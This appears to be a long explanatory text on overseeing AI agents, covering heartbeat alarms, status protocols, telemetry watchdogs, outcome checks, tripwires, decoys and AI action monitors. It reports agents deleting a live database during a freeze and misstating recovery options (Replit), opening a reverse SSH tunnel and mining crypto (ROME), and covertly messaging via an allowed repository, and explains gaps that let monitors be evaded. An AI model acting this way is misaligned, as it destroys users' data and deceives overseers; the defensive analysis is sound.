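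Requiring a fourth miss would only delay the flood of alarms in a longer outage, and it would slow every real alarm by five minutes. A better rule is to raise one alarm for the whole site when many of its agents stop reporting at once. This can hide an agent that crashed during the outage, so once the link returns, the timer should raise an alarm for each agent that does not resume reporting. Agents can also store their reports and send them late to show that they were running.

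### Five causes of silence

| Location of the fault | Example | What a second channel might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The process has crashed or the agent is logged out | The server answers, but the agent's log has stopped |
| Host | The server has lost power | The server answers by no route, but its neighbours do |
| Network | A firewall change blocks the reports | The server answers over another connection |
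| Receiver | The timer's machine is overloaded | A second receiver is still getting the reports |
| Schedule | Somebody paused the agent for maintenance | The server answers, and the change log explains the pause |

A second channel is a way to check on the agent without using the path its reports take. In Gosmar and colleagues' design, when an agent misses its deadline, the server can optionally send a request to a separate address on the agent's side. If it gets no answer, the fault could still be in the agent, the host or the network. If it gets an answer, the agent's process is running and the reporting path is probably broken. An answer does not cancel the alarm, which is sensible because an overseer who cannot receive reports cannot oversee the agent.

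The receiver is the cause people most easily overlook. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) studied SWIM, a protocol in which servers check one another and share news of failures. They ran 100 virtual machines and overloaded some for five minutes. With only four overloaded, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times. An overloaded machine processes replies late, so it can treat a neighbour that replied on time as silent and spread the error.

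Under the revised protocol, a machine that misses several replies lengthens its own timeouts, up to ninefold, because the fault may be local. With this change, healthy machines wrongly reported each other only when 32 machines were overloaded, the largest number tested.

SWIM also has a second channel. If a machine does not answer, the one checking it asks several others to try. Dadgar and colleagues added a reply that these helpers send if they get no answer either. Any such reply shows that the first machine's own connection works, and if none arrives from the helpers, the problem is probably at its own end. The invoice company could do the same by having its timer contact a server unrelated to the agents before it wakes anyone up.

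For schedule faults, a record is more useful than a probe. If somebody pauses an agent for maintenance and suspends its alarm, the suspension should expire automatically. Otherwise the agent may return to work with its alarm still off.

### Watching the watcher

If the timer stops, no alarms sound and every agent appears healthy. The fly lab's phone service could fail this way too. A second timer can monitor the first, but then somebody has to monitor the second.

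The chain doesn't have to be long. Suppose the timer breaks once a year and the invoice agent crashes once a month. If nobody checks the timer, it stays broken until somebody discovers a crash by accident. If a second timer reveals the break within a day, the agent has about a one in thirty chance of crashing in that time, so the company would miss roughly one crash in thirty years. This assumes the two timers fail independently. If they share a power supply or send their alerts through the same messaging account, one fault can stop alerts from both.

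Gosmar and colleagues apply the same rule to AI agents that monitor other agents. The monitors also send heartbeats, and if one stops, the coordinating agent should treat the silence itself as a problem, for example by reducing the permissions of the agents that monitor was watching. In a small company, a person can make the final check. The timer could send a message every morning with the number of reports it expected and the number it received. People easily overlook a routine email that fails to arrive, so checking for it should be a named person's job at the start of a shift.

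### Stopping the agent on purpose

The only convincing way to test an alarm that sounds when reports stop is to stop the reports. An expired password, an old phone number or a muted notification can break the alarm without affecting the reports, so months of punctual reports are no evidence that the alarm works. Inspectors at Waterfall checked that the Tangara's pedal worked when pressed, and the Deep Space 1 team showed that an urgent tone could be recognised on the ground, but neither test reproduced the emergency itself.

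In a drill, somebody stops the agent at a noted time and records when the alarm sounds, when a person responds and when that person finds the cause. If the alarm is meant to sound after three missed signals at five-minute intervals, an alarm after 25 minutes would mean that somebody had set the timer wrongly. The person on duty should not know the time of the drill in advance, or the response will look faster than it normally would be. Whoever runs the drill should stop the agent at a point where stopping won't leave records half changed.

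Different ways of stopping the system test different things. In the fly lab, killing the recording program might not test the phone message, because the operating system would restart the program before the service missed a check-in. Cutting the board's power would test the message, and stopping the live-video service again would test whether the original fault could recur. For the invoice agent, the company should also freeze the main work while its background processes continue. Disconnecting the network and switching off the timer would test the other parts of the chain.

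A few successful drills leave a lot of doubt. An alarm that works in ten out of ten drills could still fail in up to about a quarter of real cases, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 successes without a failure, that limit falls to about 10%. Frequent drills are practical only if they cause little disruption. In the fly lab they would cause little, because researchers still count the pupae by hand alongside the camera.

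## The Agent Status Protocol and the problem of false reports

Stopping an agent on purpose tests whether the alarm goes off when reports stop, but an agent can also fail while it keeps reporting. If the invoice agent matches payments to the wrong invoices all night but sends "healthy" every five minutes, its reports are misleading even though they all arrive on time. The overseer then has to know which parts of a report to believe.

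The Agent Status Protocol specifies its reports in enough detail to examine them field by field. Gosmar and colleagues published version 0.1 in October 2026 as a proposal for discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it.

### Five kinds of status

Agents that use the protocol send short messages to a status server, which passes every change on to dashboards and alerting programs. The server tracks five kinds of status separately because an agent can be online, lack a working tool and be waiting for someone's approval at the same time.

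| Status | What it describes | Some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and has work | idle, busy, paused, unreachable |
| Health | Whether it is able to work properly | healthy, rate-limited, quota-exhausted, stalled |
| Task | How far each job has got | working, awaiting-approval, completed, failed |
| Floor | Whose turn it is to speak when several agents talk | requesting-floor, has-floor, floor-revoked |
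| Governance | Restrictions on the agent | normal, under-review, quarantined |

When an agent starts, it registers with the server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from every second to every five minutes. It also reports each change of status as it happens, and any message it sends counts as a heartbeat. If the agent stays silent for more than 2.5 intervals, the server marks it "unreachable" and notifies whoever is watching. The agent's last known task stays on the dashboard, labeled as stale, because a task that was "working" when the reports stopped may since have finished, failed or been left half done.

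### One heartbeat, field by field

The draft includes a sample heartbeat from an imaginary research assistant.

| Field | Value in the sample | What the status server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | research-assistant | That it matches the credential used to send the message |
| Time | 17:00:10 | That it agrees with the time of arrival |
| Lifecycle | busy | Only that something is still sending messages |
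| Health | healthy | Nothing, though complaints from other agents can appear beside it |
| Progress counter | 1742 | That it has risen since the last heartbeat |
| Activity | model-call | Nothing, though the model provider's logs could confirm it |
| Response time | 820 milliseconds | Nothing |
| Workload | 2 jobs queued, 1 active, room for 4 | That it agrees with the agent's other reports |

A full message also carries a unique ID and a sequence number, so the server can discard duplicates and keep a late message from overwriting a newer one. The server can therefore establish quite reliably who sent a report and when, but not whether the work is correct. This limit is partly deliberate. Gosmar and colleagues ban prompts, outputs and user data from the messages to keep the status server from becoming a second store of confidential material. Because the server never receives an invoice, it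 cannot detect that one was matched wrongly.

The progress counter is meant to catch an agent that hangs while a background process keeps sending heartbeats. The draft also recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop. The agent raises the counter whenever it completes a step. If a task is marked "working" and the counter doesn't change for longer than the agent declared in advance, the server marks the agent "stalled". But a completed model call or tool call counts as a step, so an agent that keeps repeating the same useless query still raises its counter. The server also ignores an unchanged counter while a task is "awaiting-approval", a status the agent can normally set itself.

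The sign-off message creates another gap. An agent sends one when it shuts down cleanly, and the server then stops watching for its silence. This avoids a false alarm after every planned shutdown, but it also lets an agent switch off its own dead-man's switch with a valid message, whether by mistake or to escape oversight. The overseer could compare sign-offs with a schedule that the agent cannot edit, and treat any unexpected sign-off as an alarm.

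### When other programs disagree

The protocol also accepts status reports from sources other than the agent. A supervisor program that runs the agent's process can report a crash. A guardrail, a separate program that screens the agent's output, can mark the agent "quarantined", and the agent cannot clear that mark. A human operator can overrule the guardrail, but not vice versa. If other agents call the invoice agent and get no answer, their reports of the failure appear next to its own report that it is healthy, and the dashboard should highlight the disagreement.

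Quarantine is still only a label, which other software has to enforce. The operator can also revoke the credential the agent uses to report, but the agent can keep working without it. To stop the invoice agent, somebody would still have to close its database account.

Gosmar and colleagues concede that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false statuses indefinitely. They report no evaluation, but suggest starting with two or three agents in an existing test environment and trying a deliberately delayed response, a timeout and an interruption in reporting. Those trials would be worth doing, but they would mostly test whether the server detects late or missing reports. A trial of false reports would need an agent that marks a task "completed" without doing it.

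### Approvals and receipts

Heartbeats have a much smaller role in AZOWL AgentOps, a framework for assigning business tasks to agents. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) treats a heartbeat only as evidence that an agent's runner, the program that runs the agent on a particular computer, has reported recently. To judge an action, the overseer looks up separate records that share the task's ID. They cover who had authority to request the work, which runner currently holds it and until when, which tools that runner may use, and exactly what a person approved. The last record is a receipt, evidence from the receiving service that the action took effect.

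Suppose an agent has approval to send a report to a customer. The approval covers one file and one address. If the address changes before the agent sends the report, the approval no longer applies and the system should block the delivery, as it did in the tests.

Those tests consisted of 28 runs with made-up data, half on AZOWL and half on a comparison application built with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. Each system had one run per condition, and every action that needed approval went to a mock service. Both systems blocked work from agents that had no authority to delegate it, and neither made a delivery after the address changed. The results support keeping such records, but they give no reason to prefer AZOWL to ordinary application code that keeps the same records.

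A few records from real deployments are more informative. On one version of the software, a runner claimed a task to read a list of computers, hit an error with its model and had produced no receipt when Hong stopped observing. A "claimed" status and a recent heartbeat would have looked normal on a dashboard. Two versions later, Hong traced the same kind of run from request to receipt. The read returned eight computers, and the files at both ends had matching hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents).

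A matching hash shows that a file arrived unaltered, but the file's contents can still be wrong. In another deployed task, all four downloaded report files matched their hashes, yet the review flagged a row count and the lack of a label marking the data as synthetic.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent made a widely reported false statement during ordinary customer use. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a coding platform. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, it held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

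Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands when its database queries came back empty. No technical control enforced the freeze. The development version and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised, and the agent could write to it.

Tom's Hardware reported that when the agent was asked whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, it admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgment". That admission was true, but the agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version. In posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

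It is less clear whether the agent lied. SaaStr puts the word in quotation marks in one place, and elsewhere writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, without describing how. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. SaaStr's list of causes makes ignorance quite plausible, since the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The distinction makes little difference to the person trying to recover the data, because the statement was false either way, and SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery. The remedy was to try the rollback anyway, or to ask somebody at Replit.

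Lemkin already had reasons to doubt the agent's word. Gizmodo reports that on day four it first overwrote the app without being asked, and before the deletion Lemkin had complained of lies and made-up data. SaaStr's account mentions no alarm, and a heartbeat would not have raised one, because the agent was running. A status dashboard would probably have shown it as online, healthy and busy.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function, giving the agent access to the documentation, and adding a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction or misdescribes what it has done. SaaStr still doubted that the planning mode was an enforceable freeze.

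### How often agents misstate their work

One incident doesn't show how often agents make things up. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) reports that an automatic labeller flagged made-up content in 9 of 175 runs without planted faults, or about 5%. Only two of the nine involved invented input data. If the invoice agent made things up at the same 5% rate, it would do so on about 19 nights a year. However, Dubey mainly tested small models, so the rate may be quite different for the larger ones that companies now use. The study also drew no conclusion about detecting fabrication, because Dubey had set a minimum of ten cases in advance.

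In one batch of 30 runs, with the models set to give unusually varied output, 11 failed. Three contained made-up counts, and one included unsourced material. The other seven ended without an answer, and a few lines of code caught all seven by checking whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call.

Mistakes were much more common than fabrications. In a set of 120 runs where the agent had to report a total, it succeeded in only 52%. An agent that reports a wrongly added total has also made a false report, even if every input was real.

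### A watchdog that reads the agent's steps

An overseer can watch what an agent does instead of trusting the status it reports. Dubey built a watchdog that reads telemetry, the record of each step an agent takes, including the text it produces, the tools it calls, the results it receives, any errors and the time taken. The watchdog learns only from healthy runs, so nobody has to collect and label examples of failure.

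At each step it predicts what the next step's telemetry should look like and measures how wrong the prediction was. One strange step may mean little, so the watchdog keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is how surprising step t was compared with steps in healthy runs, and κ is an allowance subtracted at each step. With an allowance of 0.5, an ordinary step with a surprise of zero leaves the total at zero. Ten slightly odd steps with a surprise of 1 each would raise it to 5. An alarm set to sound above 4 would sound at the ninth step, although none of the steps would have been alarming alone. The threshold comes from the highest totals seen in healthy runs. The watchdog also keeps separate totals for the agent's text, its uncertainty about its words, and its actions. It responds to the highest total, so that normal readings in one do not dilute a change in another.

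All this takes less than a millisecond per step and needs no second AI model. Dubey tested it on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these runs used real tools, giving 770 in its introduction and all of them in a later section. Detection of planted faults varied widely across nine of the datasets.

| Planted fault | Share detected, from the worst dataset to the best |
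|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to another | 17% to 100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The watchdog detects odd behaviour much better than bad content. Extra measurements of what the tools returned roughly doubled the overall detection rate for content faults, to just under 60%. The watchdog still missed slow changes of goal and any wrong number in the right format. Dubey considers such wrong numbers undetectable from telemetry alone. For example, if the bank database returned a payment of £4,100 instead of £1,400, the invoice agent would behave exactly as usual.

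False alarms are the bigger obstacle to using it. In a direct comparison, the watchdog caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. At those rates, if 100 of a company's 1,000 runs failed, the watchdog would raise 54 real alarms and about 157 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

The watchdog also needs retraining for each agent. When Dubey trained it on one model and used it on another doing the same task, it was hardly better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Retraining on the new model restored most of its ability. A company that upgrades the model behind its agent would therefore have to collect a new set of healthy runs before the watchdog was of much use.

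A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed the steps and had a different pattern of misses. It caught about 55% of failures, with 5% false alarms. It caught every planted change of goal but only 18% of cases where the agent had received faulty material. The watchdog caught all cases of that kind on the same dataset. Using both makes sense if the company can afford the extra model calls.

### Checking the outcome

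Two simpler checks gave the best results in Dubey's study. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. On the same runs as the watchdog, recalculating the total caught 60% of failures, and adding the second check raised this to 96%. Neither produced a false alarm in 63 healthy runs.

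Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those same runs, which inflates the result. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the figures were 54% and 93%, again with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. With no false alarms in 127 healthy runs overall, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, but that is far below the watchdog's 17%.

The checks work only on tasks with a definite answer. For the invoice agent, a program could add up the matched invoices and compare the sum with the agent's figure, then confirm that the agent had opened both databases. The program would need its own copy of what the databases returned, one that the agent could not access.

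A failed check can also help the agent recover. Dubey resumed failing runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. When the agent was told which check had failed, but not the right answer, 45% of these runs succeeded, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. This feedback raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%.

Counting rows is an even simpler check. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which agents write the code for each stage of a data task and a separate monitor checks the output with fixed rules. The monitor warns if a stage loses 30% of its rows and treats a loss of 90% as critical. It also warns if the row count grows by 500% or the share of empty values rises by 20 percentage points.

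Such rules catch errors that produce no error message. If the invoice agent forgot to specify how invoices and payments correspond, the database might pair every invoice with every payment. With 500 of each, that gives 250,000 rows, all with sensible column names. Khurana argues that no language model would notice this by examining its own output. This claim is probably too strong, since an agent could count the rows itself, but a separate program will count them every time.

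The same idea would have caught the Replit deletion. A program that counted the executives' records every few minutes would have found 1,206 and then none. But Khurana's thresholds would be too loose for a live database. An agent could delete 340 of the 1,206 records, or 28%, without triggering a warning. It could also replace real records with invented ones and leave the count unchanged, a realistic worry given Lemkin's complaints about made-up data. Comparing a random sample of records with a backup would catch large-scale replacement.

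For actions outside the company's own systems, the overseer can check a receipt instead. If the invoice agent reports that it has emailed the list of mismatches, the mail server's log can show whether the server accepted the message. The overseer should get that log directly from the server, because a receipt copied into the agent's report is only another claim by the agent.

A missing receipt is harder to interpret. Hong had a mock service complete an action, then stopped the agent's process before it received confirmation. After a restart, the system had no record that the action had succeeded. When the service allowed lookups by the action's original ID, one query recovered the receipt. When lookups weren't available, the system stopped and left the decision to a person, because retrying could have delivered the same report twice.

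## Alibaba's ROME: a firewall alarm during training

Recalculating a total or counting rows can check an agent's assigned work, but it doesn't show what else the agent did. While a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training an agent, a firewall caught such extra activity without any information about the agent's task.

The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes ROME, an open-source model for agents that write code and do other computer tasks. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt (called an episode), and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands without affecting other computers. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and limits each one's network access.

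### An alert early in the morning

Early one morning the team held an urgent meeting because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team's graphs of training progress had shown no earlier sign of a problem.

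The paper does not say which firewall rules raised the alarm. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, its firewall can recognise mining by the addresses of known mining pools, by downloads of mining malware or by the protocols miners commonly use.

The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in. This was reasonable, since server traffic looks much the same whether a person, a program or a model caused it. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

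The team then compared the alert times with its system records and training episode traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the calls and code that led to the traffic, although this was neither part of its tasks nor needed to complete them.

In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an external address. This kind of outgoing connection gives an outside computer a way into the server, and the paper says the agent used the tunnel. The team also found cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors (GPUs) reserved for training.

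### Two records of the same event

The firewall recorded when something had happened, but not why. The training traces could explain it, but ROME's training used more than a million recorded attempts, too many for anyone to read without knowing where to look.

The firewall's location outside the sandbox also mattered, because the agent could not erase the firewall's record. The team reported no attempt by the agent to hide anything, but it listed manipulating logs among the behaviours to train out of the model.

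Matching firewall alerts to tool calls by time becomes unreliable when many agents run at once. With thousands of busy sandboxes, some agent is running code at almost any moment, so almost every alert will coincide with a tool call by chance. A match is convincing only if the firewall's record also identifies the sandbox, or if the agent's commands explain the traffic. The team examined the commands but quoted none of them in its account of the incident.

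### Changes after the incident

The team describes changes to the model's training data. It sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into problems of safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built a system that planted hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a nudge for an agent editing code to modify privileged system files as a shortcut. The team produced examples of safe behaviour in these tasks and used them in later training, but gives no figures on whether the alerts became rarer.

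Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model, but does not specify which ones.

### Gaps and rival explanations

The paper's two paragraphs on the incident give no date, no number of alerts or affected episodes, and no amount of computing time lost. They don't explain how the traffic got past the sandbox's network limits, who controlled the external address or whether the firewall blocked anything. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) says that ROME "was stopped", but the paper does not report this. The violations recurred over several runs, which suggests that the first alarm did not end them. Nobody outside the team can calculate the detection or response delay without times for the first violation, the first alert and the end of the activity.

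The passage attracted little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, posted it on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reported that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The paper does not say this. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", which may simply mean by-products.

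A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, made the same claim about motive, and commenters objected that the paper had not shown the cause. One also questioned whether ROME was responsible. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and larger models, including Claude, had generated some of ROME's training examples. The paper's references to reinforcement learning suggest that ROME was responsible, but the paper does not confirm this.

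Another commenter reported that an AI-text detector classified most of the paper as human-written but this passage as AI-written. Commenters disagreed about how far to trust the detector. Even if AI wrote the passage, the incident could still have happened, since a team can use AI to describe real events. But the detector's result is a good reason not to read too much into the word "instrumental".

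A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. A tunnel into Alibaba Cloud would be very useful to an outside attacker but is of little use to an agent that is already inside. The evidence in the paper does not rule this out, because installing a package is also a tool call, and the package could then have produced the traffic by itself.

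The first LessWrong thread also contains a second-hand quotation from a follow-up on X, attributed to Alibaba. According to this statement, a model that was investigating abnormal processor use on a server strayed from its task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. That might explain the mining alerts, but not the tunnel. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account that the mining diverted GPUs from training and raised costs.

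The alarm was useful under any of these explanations, because the servers were sending traffic they should not have sent. The explanations matter more for preventing a repeat. Safer training data might help if the model itself started the mining, but it would do little against a malicious package. Tighter limits on outgoing connections would help in both cases.

### Four kinds of tripwire

The Alibaba alarm came from network traffic. An overseer can also set tripwires on refused requests, on protected files and accounts, and on decoys.

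| Event that raises the alarm | Where the tripwire sits | What it records | Typical false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A connection to an address that is not on the allowed list | A firewall outside the agent's machine | Time, server and destination | A supplier moves its service to a new address | Misuse of an allowed address |
| A refused request | The database or other service that refuses it | Time, account and what the agent asked for | Somebody forgot to grant the agent access | Harmful actions that the account has permission to take |
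| A change to a protected file or account | A separate program that inspects the machine, or the login system's log | What changed, when and often under which account | An administrator installs an update | An agent that copies a file without changing it |
| Use of a decoy | Among real files, credentials or services, with the alarm sent elsewhere | Time and the account or machine that used it | A backup program opens the decoy file | An agent that never touches the decoy |

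Checking an agent's connections against a list of known mining pools causes few false alarms but misses any address that nobody has reported yet. An alarm for every destination that isn't on an allowed list catches unknown addresses, but somebody has to update the list whenever the agent's work changes. This is easy for the invoice agent, which needs only two databases and perhaps a mail server. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web would set off the alarm constantly.

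Whether a check can detect a tunnel also depends on where the check runs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, considers a check that reads the destinations recorded by an agent's tools. That check could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records destinations, but not if the agent had used a shell command. A firewall can detect the connection either way, because the traffic has to pass through it.

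Neither check helps if the agent misuses an address on the list. The same proposal describes OpenAI agents that used a package repository, which they had access to for downloading software, to exchange messages between separate tasks. The repository was an allowed destination, so the connections would have raised no alarm. A stricter rule would let agents read from the repository but not write to it. To enforce that, the overseer needs a record of each operation as well as its destination.

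A program can detect file changes by storing a hash of each protected file and recalculating it at intervals. A different hash means the file has changed. If the program checks every ten minutes, an agent could alter a file and restore it between two checks without raising an alarm. The operating system can close that gap by reporting each change as it happens. In either case, the agent must not be able to edit the stored hashes or turn off the reports.

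The account events to watch are new users, new access keys and wider permissions. If the invoice agent uses an administrator's tool to give its own account access to the payroll, the database will accept its requests, so the permission change may be the only event that raises an alarm.

### Why a blocked attempt is still evidence

Refusing a request prevents harm but doesn't solve the problem. The agent tried to do something unexpected, and its next attempt may reach something that nobody thought to block.

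If the invoice agent requests the payroll at 02:11 and is denied access, the cause may be a mistyped table name. If it then requests a backup of the payroll and tries to log in with another account, a simple mistake is much less likely. A log of only successful actions would include none of these attempts.

If an agent's training score depends only on whether it completes its task, an episode that includes a blocked attempt at mining can still score well, and training may then make the attempt more likely. A firewall that blocked the traffic without alerting anyone would protect the network but leave the behaviour in place.

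In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes how his team tests a control placed between an agent and its tools. The control passes only if the forbidden action has no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record of the attempt and the reason for stopping it. Assaraf has a commercial interest in monitoring, but requiring such a record is sensible whoever supplies the software.

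### Decoys tested on AI agents

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on small language models, most of which were told to attack a mock service containing made-up records. Exporting the records required a key, and a debugging page leaked the real one.

In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this route, including a backup file with a fake key and an internal service that looked outdated. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same when the outdated-looking service also generated endless false leads. Ghifiardi ran each version only once, so the test shows that an agent can bypass decoys but not how often it will.

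For the main experiment, Ghifiardi put the decoy where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked the service in 60 sessions, with instructions on where to look.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker exported records | Sessions in which the system cut off the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplies a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

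Ghifiardi ran the sessions in 20 matched sets. In every set, the attacker succeeded with the real key and failed with the fake one. If the defence made no difference, the chance of all 20 differences being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 500,000. Removing the page worked just as well, so the decoy prevented nothing extra, but it did identify the attacker in 19 sessions.

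In the other session, the model opened the debugging page but then sent a key that the service did not recognise. The service refused the request, but the decoy raised no alarm. A tripwire on refused requests would have caught the attempt.

A decoy can also trigger an automatic response. In a separate test on Google Cloud, an attacking program that already held a valid key logged in to a decoy server. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, the system had revoked the program's access and refused its next export request. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. Automation removes most of the response delay, but an innocent agent that triggers the alarm also loses its access before anyone can review what happened.

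In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the service together. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the fake key instead and lost its access. In another group test, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and did not use it. The first test shows that touching a decoy does not prove bad intent, though two agents are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension in these tests.

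Three attackers in the second group test used the fake key, and the system cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after the page supplied it. The service refused all 58 requests they made after that. Some of those requests reused the same fake key minutes later, which made an innocent mistake less plausible.

More capable models may behave differently. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy computers and avoid them. It also describes a system that adds fake files during an attack and chooses them to suit what the agent has already done, which might make them harder to ignore. Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to disrupt an attacker. Ghifiardi left these instructions out, and a company should also leave them out of decoys near its own agents, because they could disrupt an agent that is working properly.

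A fake key in the invoice folder could lead the invoice agent to make the same mistake as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent. A better place is beside the payroll files, which the agent has no reason to open. The alarm should sound when somebody tries to log in with the key, rather than when something opens the file, because backup programs and virus scanners will open it every night. An agent that copied the payroll files and ignored the key would still escape notice, so the company would also need an alarm on those files.

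## Snowflake, Anthropic and OpenAI: how often action alarms are right

Most out-of-scope actions are harder to recognise than the use of a decoy because they are ordinary commands on real systems. An agent that deletes a folder may be following instructions or making a serious mistake, and a fixed rule often cannot separate the two cases. Some companies therefore have a second AI model compare the agent's actions with its task.

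The data platform company Snowflake published results from such a monitor in October 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unless the text names another tester, the error rates below come from the companies' own tests, which differed from company to company.

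| | Snowflake's detector | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The whole session, including tool results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Requests to act outside the sandbox, in the light of the user's intent and the security policy |
| When it acts | After the actions | Before the action | Before the action |
| False alarms | 561 of 610 flagged sessions were authorised work | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | At most 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
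| Misses | Not published | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Snowflake's false-alarm figure is a share of the alarms, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's are shares of the actions the monitor should have allowed. A monitor can wrongly flag only a very small share of harmless actions and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

### Why authorised work looks like an attack

Snowflake's detector puts the events of a session in order, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. One stage selects suspicious activity and a separate stage judges it. If the model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the system records a failure rather than a clean result.

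Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in Snowflake's internal data. They confirmed 21, classed two more as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work. That is a precision of about 3.4%, or one confirmed case for every 29 reviews. Even if all the candidates and unresolved cases were real, precision would rise only to 8%.

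Snowflake warns against treating this as the detector's accuracy in production, partly because the reviewers used a conservative standard. The review also could not measure misses, because it covered only sessions the detector had flagged.

Most of the false alarms came from security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and similar work. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why the invoice agent cannot open the payments database. The agent lists the account's permissions, checks which machines on the network respond and searches the configuration files for the password in use. An intruder who had just broken in would do the same, because both need to know what the account can access. The commands don't show that the engineer is authorized and the intruder is not. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for this context.

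In another post, Snowflake describes what happened when its monitor had that context. The monitor analysed about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's defences by attacking them. It initially found risky activity by every one of these users, but raised no alerts after taking their authorised scope into account. This was correct if they all stayed within that scope, but a monitor that excused authorised testers too readily would also have raised no alerts.

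Snowflake also tried the monitor on about 12,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) from ordinary engineering staff, and it flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed a real problem in one case, where an agent had ended a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a network scan. One in three is much better than one in 29, but three cases are too few to establish a rate, and this trial counted people instead of sessions.

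### Auto mode and the question of consent

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that over time they stopped paying close attention. Auto mode instead uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks an action before it happens. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

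Tools that only read or search run without this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Anthropic also removes tool results from its input, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions.

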